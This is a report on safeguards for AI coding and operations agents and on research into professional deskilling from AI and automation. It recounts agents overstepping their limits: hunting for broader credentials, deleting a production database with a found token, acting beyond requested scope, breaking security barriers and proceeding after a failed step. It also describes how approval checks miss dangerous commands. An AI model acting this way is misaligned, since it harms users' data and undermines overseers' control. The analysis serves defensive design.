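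Restricting an agent's account does little good if the agent can find credentials with broader access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's incident log, of an agent that met a login error and began searching for other credentials without asking. The PocketOS agent similarly used a token it had found. Teams therefore need to remove unneeded credentials from any machine the agent can read. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes that he wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. He is thinking mainly of attacks, but the same limits also reduce the damage from mistakes.

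Tight limits also interfere with legitimate work, and people respond by loosening them. Some coding agents run commands in a sandbox, which restricts those commands to part of the computer. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes can block ordinary tests and builds, and that repeated requests to run commands outside the sandbox push users to turn it off. Permissions that allow a wanted change can also allow an unwanted one. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked.

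Separating test systems from production is a form of least privilege that depends less on getting each permission right. Replit's live data shared a database with the test data, so no sensible permission could have protected it. The separation has to cover accounts and credentials as well as data. PocketOS had a separate staging system, but the token on the developer's machine worked in both staging and production.

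### Previewing changes

Before a change happens, a preview lists its effects, such as "delete one database, change two settings". On Railway's website, changes wait in such a list until the user deploys them, and Railway's agent adds every destructive operation to that list. Jason Lemkin had instructed Replit's agent to show a preview, but a preview could have protected him only if software had held back the changes.

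Many coding agents show only the command they are about to run. Users may learn very little from this, because a routine build command can also run code that alters files elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS, a file system that records a command's actual effects. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and takes a snapshot after each command so that the agent can inspect the changes and undo them.

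The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the job, but the user could still reject them because they had not reached the real files. On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it (99%) and interrupted the user less. YoloFS protects files on the user's own computer, so it would not have protected PocketOS's database, which was at a hosting company.

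People also seem to pay more attention to a plan than to a single command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents and 3% of its individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan only because they prefer a different design, so the 39% is weak evidence of how many dangers they catch, but it suggests that they read the plans.

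### Approval gates and approval fatigue

An approval gate is most useful for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data, paying somebody or widening an account's permissions. The agent's account must not be able to approve its own actions. Amazon introduced peer review after the Cost Explorer outage but, as The Stack noted, didn't specify in its announcement who counts as a peer.

The best evidence on how carefully people approve requests comes from the study with 1,053 testers, which Anthropic commissioned. The testers were paid to do coding work in a test environment and didn't know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

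This is usually called approval fatigue, meaning that people stop reading prompts after approving many harmless ones. Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why more than four in five testers approved the command near the start. They may have had little reason to care, since they weren't working on their own systems. Engineers working on a live database could well do better. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, so an independent replication would be valuable.

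Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but a quarter of interactive sessions now start with the prompts switched off. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. An agent that learns its permissions from past approvals could therefore treat a tired user's clicks as real consent.

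People did much better in an experiment with fewer prompts and everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of those.

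Another group in Yan's experiment first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but stopped only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The groups differed in several ways, so the reason for the low rate is unclear. Still, the result suggests that seeing fewer prompts doesn't automatically make people careful.

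### Asking about fewer actions

Reviewing only irreversible actions could catch more of the harmful ones than reviewing every action. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a week, of which 20 are irreversible, and 2% of those 20 are harmful. That makes 0.4 harmful actions a week, or about 21 a year. If reviewers must approve all 2,000 actions and catch 30% of the harmful ones, about 15 a year get through. If they review only the 20 irreversible actions and catch 90% of the harmful ones, about two a year get through.

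Selective review can also take less time. Approving every action at ten seconds each takes about 289 hours a year, while reviewing only the irreversible ones at five minutes each takes about 87 hours.

The benefit depends on the software flagging the right actions. If it fails to flag a fifth of the harmful ones, nobody reviews those, and about six a year get through instead of two. Selective review still does better than approving everything as long as the software flags more than a third of the harmful actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires, in which sending the reviewer more actions can make the system less safe. The paper didn't test this on people.

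The example's 90% catch rate is optimistic. If reviewers of the 20 actions caught only 17%, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, about 17 harmful actions a year would remain. If they caught 60%, as in Yan's experiment, about eight would remain. A shorter queue gives reviewers time to check each action properly, but they also need to see what it will do and whether anyone can reverse it.

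Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype built by an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. The prototype used a small model to approve routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person.

### Automated approval

Claude Code's current default goes further and leaves most approvals to a second model. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions, because Anthropic found that including them made the check less accurate. A fast filter flags anything doubtful, and a slower stage reasons about whether to block it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

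The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, or 89%. Human testers refused only six of the dangerous commands it allowed, so also requiring approval from tired reviewers would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. Willison accepts that an automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it.

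Real out-of-scope actions are harder to judge than planted commands. In an earlier test on 52 such actions, the check missed 17%. In most of these misses, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up" some work, for instance, does not authorise erasing its history. The check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which is probably why people leave it switched on.

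Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose between the two, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap. For high-stakes changes to production, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves.

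Experienced users seem to rely less on approving each action and more on watching the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works when a task drifts off course over several minutes, but it could not have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

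### Staged rollout and rate limits

In a staged rollout, software applies a change to a few machines and continues only if they stay healthy for a set time. The service in the earlier example can lose 100 of its 1,000 machines, so if an agent changes one machine, then ten, then 80, the service survives even if the fault shows only at the third stage. The wait between stages has to be longer than the fault takes to appear, so a staged rollout works poorly against a memory leak that takes a week to cause trouble.

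A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. For example, a team might allow ten restarts an hour, after which the software refuses and calls a person. Anthropic reports that one of its agents tried to stop programs on roughly two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have removed hundreds of graphics chips from training jobs in progress. The automated check caught it. A rate limit would have contained the damage whether or not anything identified the command as a mistake.

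These limits on speed and spread suit cases like the one on Amazon's retail site, where an engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. In an internal note that Roytburg describes, an Amazon executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Such limits don't help when all the data are in one database, because a single permitted command can delete it.

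### Delayed deletion, backups and rollback

Delayed deletion hides data at once but erases it only after a set period. The delay must apply to every way of deleting data, which Railway's didn't until after the PocketOS deletion. Eleven days before that deletion, another customer had asked on Railway's support forum for help with a deleted volume, in the thread *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee explained that the recovery period applied only to deletions made through the website.

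Even with a delay on deletion, customers are cut off until someone restores the data. The delay also usually protects only whole files or volumes, so an agent can still overwrite a file or empty a table inside a database. Replit's agent changed the contents of a database, so a delay on deleting the database would not have helped.

Backups cover more kinds of damage, provided that the agent can't delete them. The team should keep them under an account the agent can't access, preferably with another provider or at another site. It also needs copies from several dates, because the latest one may already contain the damage. A team can only know that a backup works by restoring it, which it can do every month on a spare machine, checking the contents and timing how long it takes. With monthly tests, PocketOS would have known before the emergency that the backup it could restore without help was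 three months old.

A rollback may fail if the new version has already converted data to a format the old version can't read, so teams often make such changes in a separate step. Logging each operation before it runs helps people work out what to reverse. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recommends this, along with read-only backups and versioned data.

The agent that caused the damage may be the wrong one to repair it. Vanlightly describes a case in which Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, tried to create a folder, failed, and proceeded as if it had succeeded. It then lost the user's files by moving them one at a time to the nonexistent folder. When the user asked it to undo this, it searched for the files in that folder. The same error caused the loss and made the repair fail, so people need a way to recover that doesn't depend on the agent.

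### What nobody can undo

A team can compensate for some actions but can't restore the earlier state, because the effects have spread to people and systems it doesn't control. The sender of an email can follow it with a correction, but the recipient may already have read the message and forwarded it or acted on it. The team can replace a leaked password in minutes and still not know who used it or what they copied. Refunding a mistaken payment returns the money, though perhaps too late for a customer whose rent was due.

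When an agent can send email, safeguards have to work before a message goes out. The agent can write a draft for a person to send, or the mail system can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so that someone can cancel them. The team can also restrict which addresses the agent may write to, or how many messages it may send in an hour. If a wrong message does go out, an exact record of who received it makes the correction quicker.

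### Safeguards that users misunderstand

At Railway, the safeguard worked as designed but didn't cover what the customer needed. This seems to be a common way for people to lose control of an agent. In a separate study, Yan's *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), the researcher searched public problem reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and reconstructed 30 episodes in detail. Yan compared what each person had relied on with what the software enforced:

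| What went wrong | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The safeguard existed, but its reach was not visible | 17 |
| The person relied on an instruction as if software enforced it | 5 |
| The person didn't know the agent or tool could do something | 5 |
| The person understood the safeguard correctly, and it failed | 3 |

In one of the 17 episodes, a user's safety rules covered only some ways of changing a file. The agent used another way and corrupted a file, which the user noticed only days later. By then the damage had reached the backups, so restoring them brought it back. In one of the three episodes where a safeguard failed, the product listed the user's rules as active but did not apply them. More reliable safeguards would help with that episode, but for most of the other episodes, products need to show more clearly what each safeguard covers.

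In three episodes, poor visibility also led the software to block an action the user had clearly authorised, without offering a way to allow it. This gives users a reason to turn safeguards off.

Nobody in the 30 episodes reported noticing the problem before the action began. Nine people noticed during the action, five noticed afterwards but before it had further effects, and the other 16 noticed only after it had done damage. Intervening fully contained the problem in six episodes and partly contained it in eight. When one user told the agent to stop, it stopped editing but then, unasked, tried to reverse its edits in a way that could have destroyed unsaved work. A stop button is therefore more useful if it also shows what the agent has finished, what it has cancelled and what is still running.

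Yan chose episodes with detailed records and coded them alone, so the counts show how control can fail but not how often. They do suggest testing a safeguard before relying on it. A team can easily do this by having the agent attempt the forbidden action, by each route it normally uses, on something worthless such as an empty test database. Some rules in Yan's episodes were listed but not applied, which reading the settings page would not have revealed.

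### Should agents respond first to incidents?

Two engineers disagree about how much freedom these safeguards can justify. Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that companies built on-call work around a shortage of human attention. Teams set their alerts to go off rarely because each one may wake somebody. An agent doesn't need sleep, so it could investigate far more warnings, including small changes that people now ignore. It would repair what it could, and when it found something new, it would collect the evidence and page an engineer. Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, thinks this is becoming urgent because agents now write code faster than people can find out what it broke.

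Hochstein worries that an agent facing an incident it can't resolve would keep attempting repairs instead of calling for help. Agents are promising for resolving incidents because a system that controls another has to be complex enough to handle all the states the other can get into. But the same complexity makes them hard to predict, and he expects better models to behave more strangely, not more like humans. He points to a talk in which OpenAI described agents that had broken through security barriers to get their work done, which no reasonable colleague would do.

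Much depends on whether an agent can recognize when a problem is beyond its ability. Current evidence supports Hochstein's worry, since agents often settle on the first plausible cause and may name one even where official investigators could not. Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, also reports in the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that models still confuse correlation with causation when they look for root causes.

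The two engineers disagree less about investigation than about repair. Tane advises teams to start by giving an agent read access only, having it investigate their noisiest alert each time it fires, and counting over two weeks how often an engineer finds anything the agent missed. This is a sensible start, but a noisy alert is mostly false alarms, so a good result would be weak evidence that the agent can investigate the rare incidents that concern Hochstein.

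Tane also wants most investigations to end in a proposed code change that a person accepts or rejects, which prevents an agent from repeatedly altering the live system by itself. This safeguard may be weak at three in the morning, because an engineer woken to approve a fix may be in no position to judge it. On the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), the software founder Nawaz Dhandala said he would now put an agent on call, which he would not have done six months earlier. An engineer would still approve each fix, but his 22 engineers ship half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it.

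Others would keep agents from making repairs during an incident. Beth Adele Long, who advises companies on incidents, favours read-only access in Salter's *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (2026). She thinks any permission powerful enough to be useful is probably dangerous too, and that a strange change by an agent would make an already confusing incident harder to understand. An agent with read-only access can still handle part of the first response. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how the company has Claude read every relevant alert and use written criteria to decide whether to page an engineer or leave the matter until morning. The remaining danger is that the agent leaves a real emergency until morning.

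Hochstein's scenario is a forecast, and nobody has yet measured how often agents acting as first responders make incidents worse. A team that wants to give an agent more than read-only access can start with a few tested, reversible repairs, such as rolling back the latest release. The team can allow one attempt per incident, after which the software withdraws the agent's permission to make changes and pages an engineer. The engineer then has at most one change by the agent to understand.

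## Do experienced professionals lose skills when they rely on AI?

Experienced professionals can lose skills when a machine takes over part of their work, but the evidence that AI causes this is limited and mixed. After four Polish clinics introduced an AI that spots growths in the bowel, their doctors found fewer growths when working without it than they had before it arrived. A Norwegian trial found no significant loss among doctors who had stopped using a similar AI. Nobody seems to have done a controlled study of whether experienced engineers lose skills this way.

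### Why reliable automation could weaken its operators

Many safeguards for AI agents end by paging an engineer, so they depend on her still being able to solve the problem. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic reason to doubt that she will be. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants under automatic control, and her argument has four steps:

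1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify, and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails.
2. Skills and knowledge fade when people don't use them.
3. When people have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.
4. Therefore, the more reliable the automation, the less prepared people are for the work it leaves them.

In Bainbridge's example, an experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After years of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time still worked well partly because their operators had once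 run them by hand, an experience later generations wouldn't have.

She also describes a problem that affects people who have kept their skills. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system starts without that knowledge. Even a skilled engineer paged at two in the morning is in the same position.

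The argument could fail at any of the first three steps. The first fails if the automation also handles the hard cases or leaves people enough work to stay in practice. Bainbridge accepts that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience. The second fails if people who have worked with automation for years do as well without it as they did before they had it, and as well as similar colleagues who never had it. The third fails where people can take over easily, for example because a plant can shut down safely or a rollback ends the outage.

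AI agents make the first step less certain than it was in 1983, because they also try to fix faults that nobody anticipated. But the incidents they can't solve still go to a person, and those are likely to be the hardest. Most of the evidence is about the second step, whether skills fade.

### A drop in detection in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and can remove adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

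*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The AI was on for some days and off for others because the centres were taking part in a randomised trial of AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

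The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 colonoscopies) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Only four of the 19 doctors improved.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) presents this as a sign of how quickly AI can erode ability. However, the study compares two periods and has no group of similar doctors who worked without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop.

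The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which could explain part of the drop in the detection rate, since younger people have fewer adenomas. In this study, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger patients. At those rates, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to fall by about 29 points for age alone to lower the detection rate by six points, and the medians suggest a much smaller shift. The share of men rose, which should have increased the detection rate, since men have more adenomas. The drop also remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

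Unrecorded differences are harder to rule out. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of the patients. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list, who may have been at lower risk than the patients the centres had seen in the autumn.

The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards, including those with AI. If the increase made doctors hurry, they could have missed more, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. But the extra patients largely filled places that the screening programme had left empty, so the doctors weren't necessarily busier.

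Chance may also have exaggerated the drop. The detection rate fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which the researchers say could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The difference between male and female doctors seems to follow a similar pattern. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%.

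On days with AI, the doctors' detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before they had any AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have got worse, with AI making up for about half of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation, and suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison groups had got worse at working without it.

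The number of adenomas per colonoscopy also fell in the study, from 0.54 to 0.43. This was about the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review by Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), repeats the common criticism that other measures such as this one didn't decline significantly, which is weaker than it sounds given the size of the fall. The number of advanced adenomas stayed the same, at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but these are so rare that the study could easily have missed a fall of a fifth.

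### Lost skill or less attention

Even if AI caused the drop, lack of practice is unlikely to be the reason. The doctors did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, more than four-fifths as many as in the first, so they were still getting practice. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades.

More likely, the doctors paid less attention because they had got used to a system that pointed things out. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

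In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable explanation, which they call "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may watch each frame less closely and put more effort into other parts of the examination, such as seeing more of the bowel wall. This is possible, but the study didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. In a reply to this and other letters, three of the study's researchers say they designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

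If the problem is attention, doctors should recover soon after they stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers measured the share of the trial's 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 millimetres or more.

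The six experienced doctors had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies. They found such a polyp in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had AI, 26.7% while they had it and 27.2% afterwards. Three did worse at the end than at the start, and three did better. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. Their rate was 36.3% after it was removed, but some of them did very few colonoscopies in that period. After allowing for differences between the doctors, the researchers found no significant change from the start.

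The table compares the experienced doctors in the two countries. An odds ratio below 1 means they found growths less often in the later period.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Growths counted | Adenomas | Polyps of 5 mm or more |
| Later colonoscopies without AI | While the doctors used AI on other days | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
| Rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% |
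| Later rate without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

A true odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 would fit both results, so they are more compatible than they look. At 0.76, the Norwegian rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one, although its best estimate is much smaller.

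Pedersen and colleagues think the timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so any harm may fade once people stop using AI. This fits the idea that attention is the problem. But AI hadn't improved the experienced Norwegians' results, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which AI is best known for finding. Like the Polish study, it had no comparison group, so ordinary changes over time could have hidden a loss.

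Doctors in a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also maintained their detection rate without AI, and those with the highest rates kept improving. Pedersen and colleagues warn that doctors' growing experience over the three years could mask a loss of skill. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, reports that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI, and suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, a good detection rate could hide a more serious problem, but the problem would be in how doctors work with AI, not a loss of skill.

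### Which skills fade

Airline pilots have used automation for much longer than doctors have used AI. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and recorded the pilots' errors.

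The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even though only two said they ever practised with all the automation off. Without the autopilot or the display that shows a pilot how to steer, they went off course on only one of 48 course assignments during arrival. They had more trouble holding the right speed. During an aborted landing, in one of the two hand-flown conditions, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions.

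The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. Normally a computer follows the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. Without it, only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, the approach and the aborted landing with no significant navigation errors. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the permitted altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. Nearly all of them could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they went wrong because they didn't consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

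The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and disabled the warnings. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't compare the faulty instrument with the others. When one altimeter lagged, five pilots never checked the alternatives, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times.

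These results are probably a better guide to operations work than the colonoscopy studies, because an engineer investigating an outage also has to notice an odd reading, check it against an independent source and choose the next step. After a year with an assistant, she may type commands as quickly as before but be worse at deciding which ones to run.

However, Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, and had no earlier scores and no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation. They could therefore measure how well the pilots performed but not whether their skills had declined, and some may never have been good at handling rare faults. Pilots who said they practised with puzzling instrument readings at work did no better than the rest, perhaps because their training repeated a few familiar faults.

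Mind-wandering may help explain why some pilots did badly. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose thoughts strayed more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). Pilots who follow what the automation is doing may keep their skills longer. But with only 16 pilots, these correlations are imprecise, and weaker pilots may simply daydream more.

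Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that did measure a loss. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues reported on pilots they had trained to proficiency and retested after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations. This supports Bainbridge's second step, at least for mental skills. However, newly trained pilots who stop flying altogether are an extreme case, since an engineer who uses an assistant still does some of the work herself.

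### Losses that nobody notices

A company may not find out that it has lost a skill until it needs it. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an IT services firm that stopped using its software for fixed-asset accounting, which tracks long-lasting property such as equipment. The software wasn't AI. According to Lenharo, the accountants had used it for more than a decade. iTnews' *AI and skillsets* adds that the firm removed it during a reorganisation and expected fixed-asset accountants to know how to do the work themselves. But they had forgotten several routine tasks and had to relearn them, which disrupted the firm's work.

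Bainbridge was mainly concerned with rare emergencies, but these accountants had trouble with everyday work. Their loss of skill had no visible effect as long as the software did that work for them. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) explain that this can happen because people and their organisation become complacent as they rely more on automation. They pay less attention to what the system is doing, check its output less carefully and make less effort to maintain their own competence. Their skills then erode, and they and their managers may not notice.

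The accountants' case is good evidence that such a loss can happen and stay hidden, but poor evidence of how common or large such losses are. The accountants all worked at one firm, and nobody had tested them before they began using the software. They had also gone a decade without doing the task, which is much longer than any engineer has used a modern AI agent.

### What is known about engineers and operators

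The evidence on engineers so far is mostly about their worries and working habits. According to a July 2026 review by Margondai and colleagues, the evidence on deskilling in software engineering consists only of self-reports and industry telemetry, which is data collected automatically about the code developers produce. Telemetry can show that code has changed since AI arrived, but not how well developers would do without AI. The review covers much more than deskilling, so it may have missed a controlled study, and one may have appeared since.

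Lenharo's article describes an experiment that measured how much software engineers learned from a coding task. The experiment did not test whether they lost skills they already had, although the article's subheading says that studies show AI degrading engineers' abilities.

Surveys of how worried professionals are can't show whether they have lost skills. Lenharo reports that in a survey of US health-care workers, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Some of them may be worried because they have read about the Polish study. A low figure wouldn't be reassuring either, since people can lose a skill without noticing.

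The gap may exist partly because AI researchers have paid little attention to the subject. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none about deskilling. They point out that harm to people's thinking is hard to identify early, and that AI companies have no obvious financial reason to make users less reliant on their products. A keyword search will miss papers that use other terms, and studies of engineers may well be published in other fields. The search is therefore better evidence of what AI researchers care about than of whether a study exists.

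Studies of earlier technologies give some reason to doubt that AI will do much harm, but they are weak evidence about experts who stop doing part of their job. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills, though students with calculators still have teachers who make them practise. Margondai and colleagues also cite an analysis of 57 studies, with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. However, people in good mental health may be more likely to use technology.

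Satellite navigation may be a closer comparison, because it also takes over the decision about what to do next. In a study that the same review cites, habitual users had worse spatial memory, and it declined faster over three years.

How much practice engineers lose will depend on which tasks they hand over to AI. An assistant that only sorts alerts takes away little practice, because most alerts call for no action. An agent that investigates and repairs faults takes away much more. Suppose five engineers each handle ten real incidents a year. If an agent resolves 90% of these incidents, each engineer is left with one a year, probably a hard one. In the 1971 experiment, pilots' mental skills had declined after four months without practice. Engineers would still get some practice from building and testing systems, but nobody has measured whether that is enough to keep them good at diagnosing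 faults.

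## Do newcomers learn less when an assistant does the work?

Newcomers often learn less when an assistant does the work for them, at least in tests given soon afterwards. In an experiment published in January 2026, developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library averaged 50% on a quiz about it, compared with 67% for those who worked without AI. But some people learn from AI and retain what they learn, including customer service staff who remained faster even when their AI tool was down. How much people learn seems to depend largely on how much of the thinking the assistant leaves to them.

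### Never acquiring a skill

Newcomers who have always worked with an assistant may never develop a skill in the first place, unlike a doctor who gets worse at spotting growths. To show that a skill was lost, researchers have to test the same people before and after they start using AI. To show that newcomers failed to learn, they have to compare them with a similar group that did the same work without AI. That comparison is easier to arrange because an hour-long experiment can include a whole lesson.

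An experienced engineer can be a newcomer too. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that a professional who starts using an unfamiliar library is still forming that skill.

### Developers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 developers. All of them used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that switch between several jobs while waiting for slow ones to finish. Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, calls the developers mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

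The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to retrieve records and handle missing ones. Half the developers, chosen at random, had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution if asked. Everyone could search the web. They knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers told them to work as fast as they could. The quiz had 14 questions, and nobody could use AI for it.

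The AI group scored about a quarter lower than the other group (50% against 67%), a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is only about 15 percentage points. The gap is large either way. It equals 0.74 standard deviations, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the average developer with AI did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the other group. The result was nearly the same after the researchers adjusted for how quickly each developer had finished a warm-up task.

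The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average (23 minutes against 25), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some developers spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. AI may have helped more than the averages show, because four of the 26 developers without it ran out of time on the second task, while everybody with AI finished. In an earlier pilot with 20 developers, AI saved a significant amount of time, but the group without it got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study. A current coding agent would probably finish both tasks much faster than GPT-4o's users did, so the lack of a time saving is the result most likely to be out of date.

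The two groups differed most on questions about debugging, which engineers have to do when an assistant's fix fails, and least on questions about reading code. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the typical developer with AI ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, such as starting a job and never waiting for its result, and the quiz tested the same ideas. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the developers without AI got better at debugging because they had to do more of it. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is tentative.

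### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers with AI into six patterns:

| What the developer did | Developers | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the AI debug or check the code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
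| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 developers in the top three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, about the same as the developers who had no AI. This doesn't establish that asking for explanations cancels the harm.

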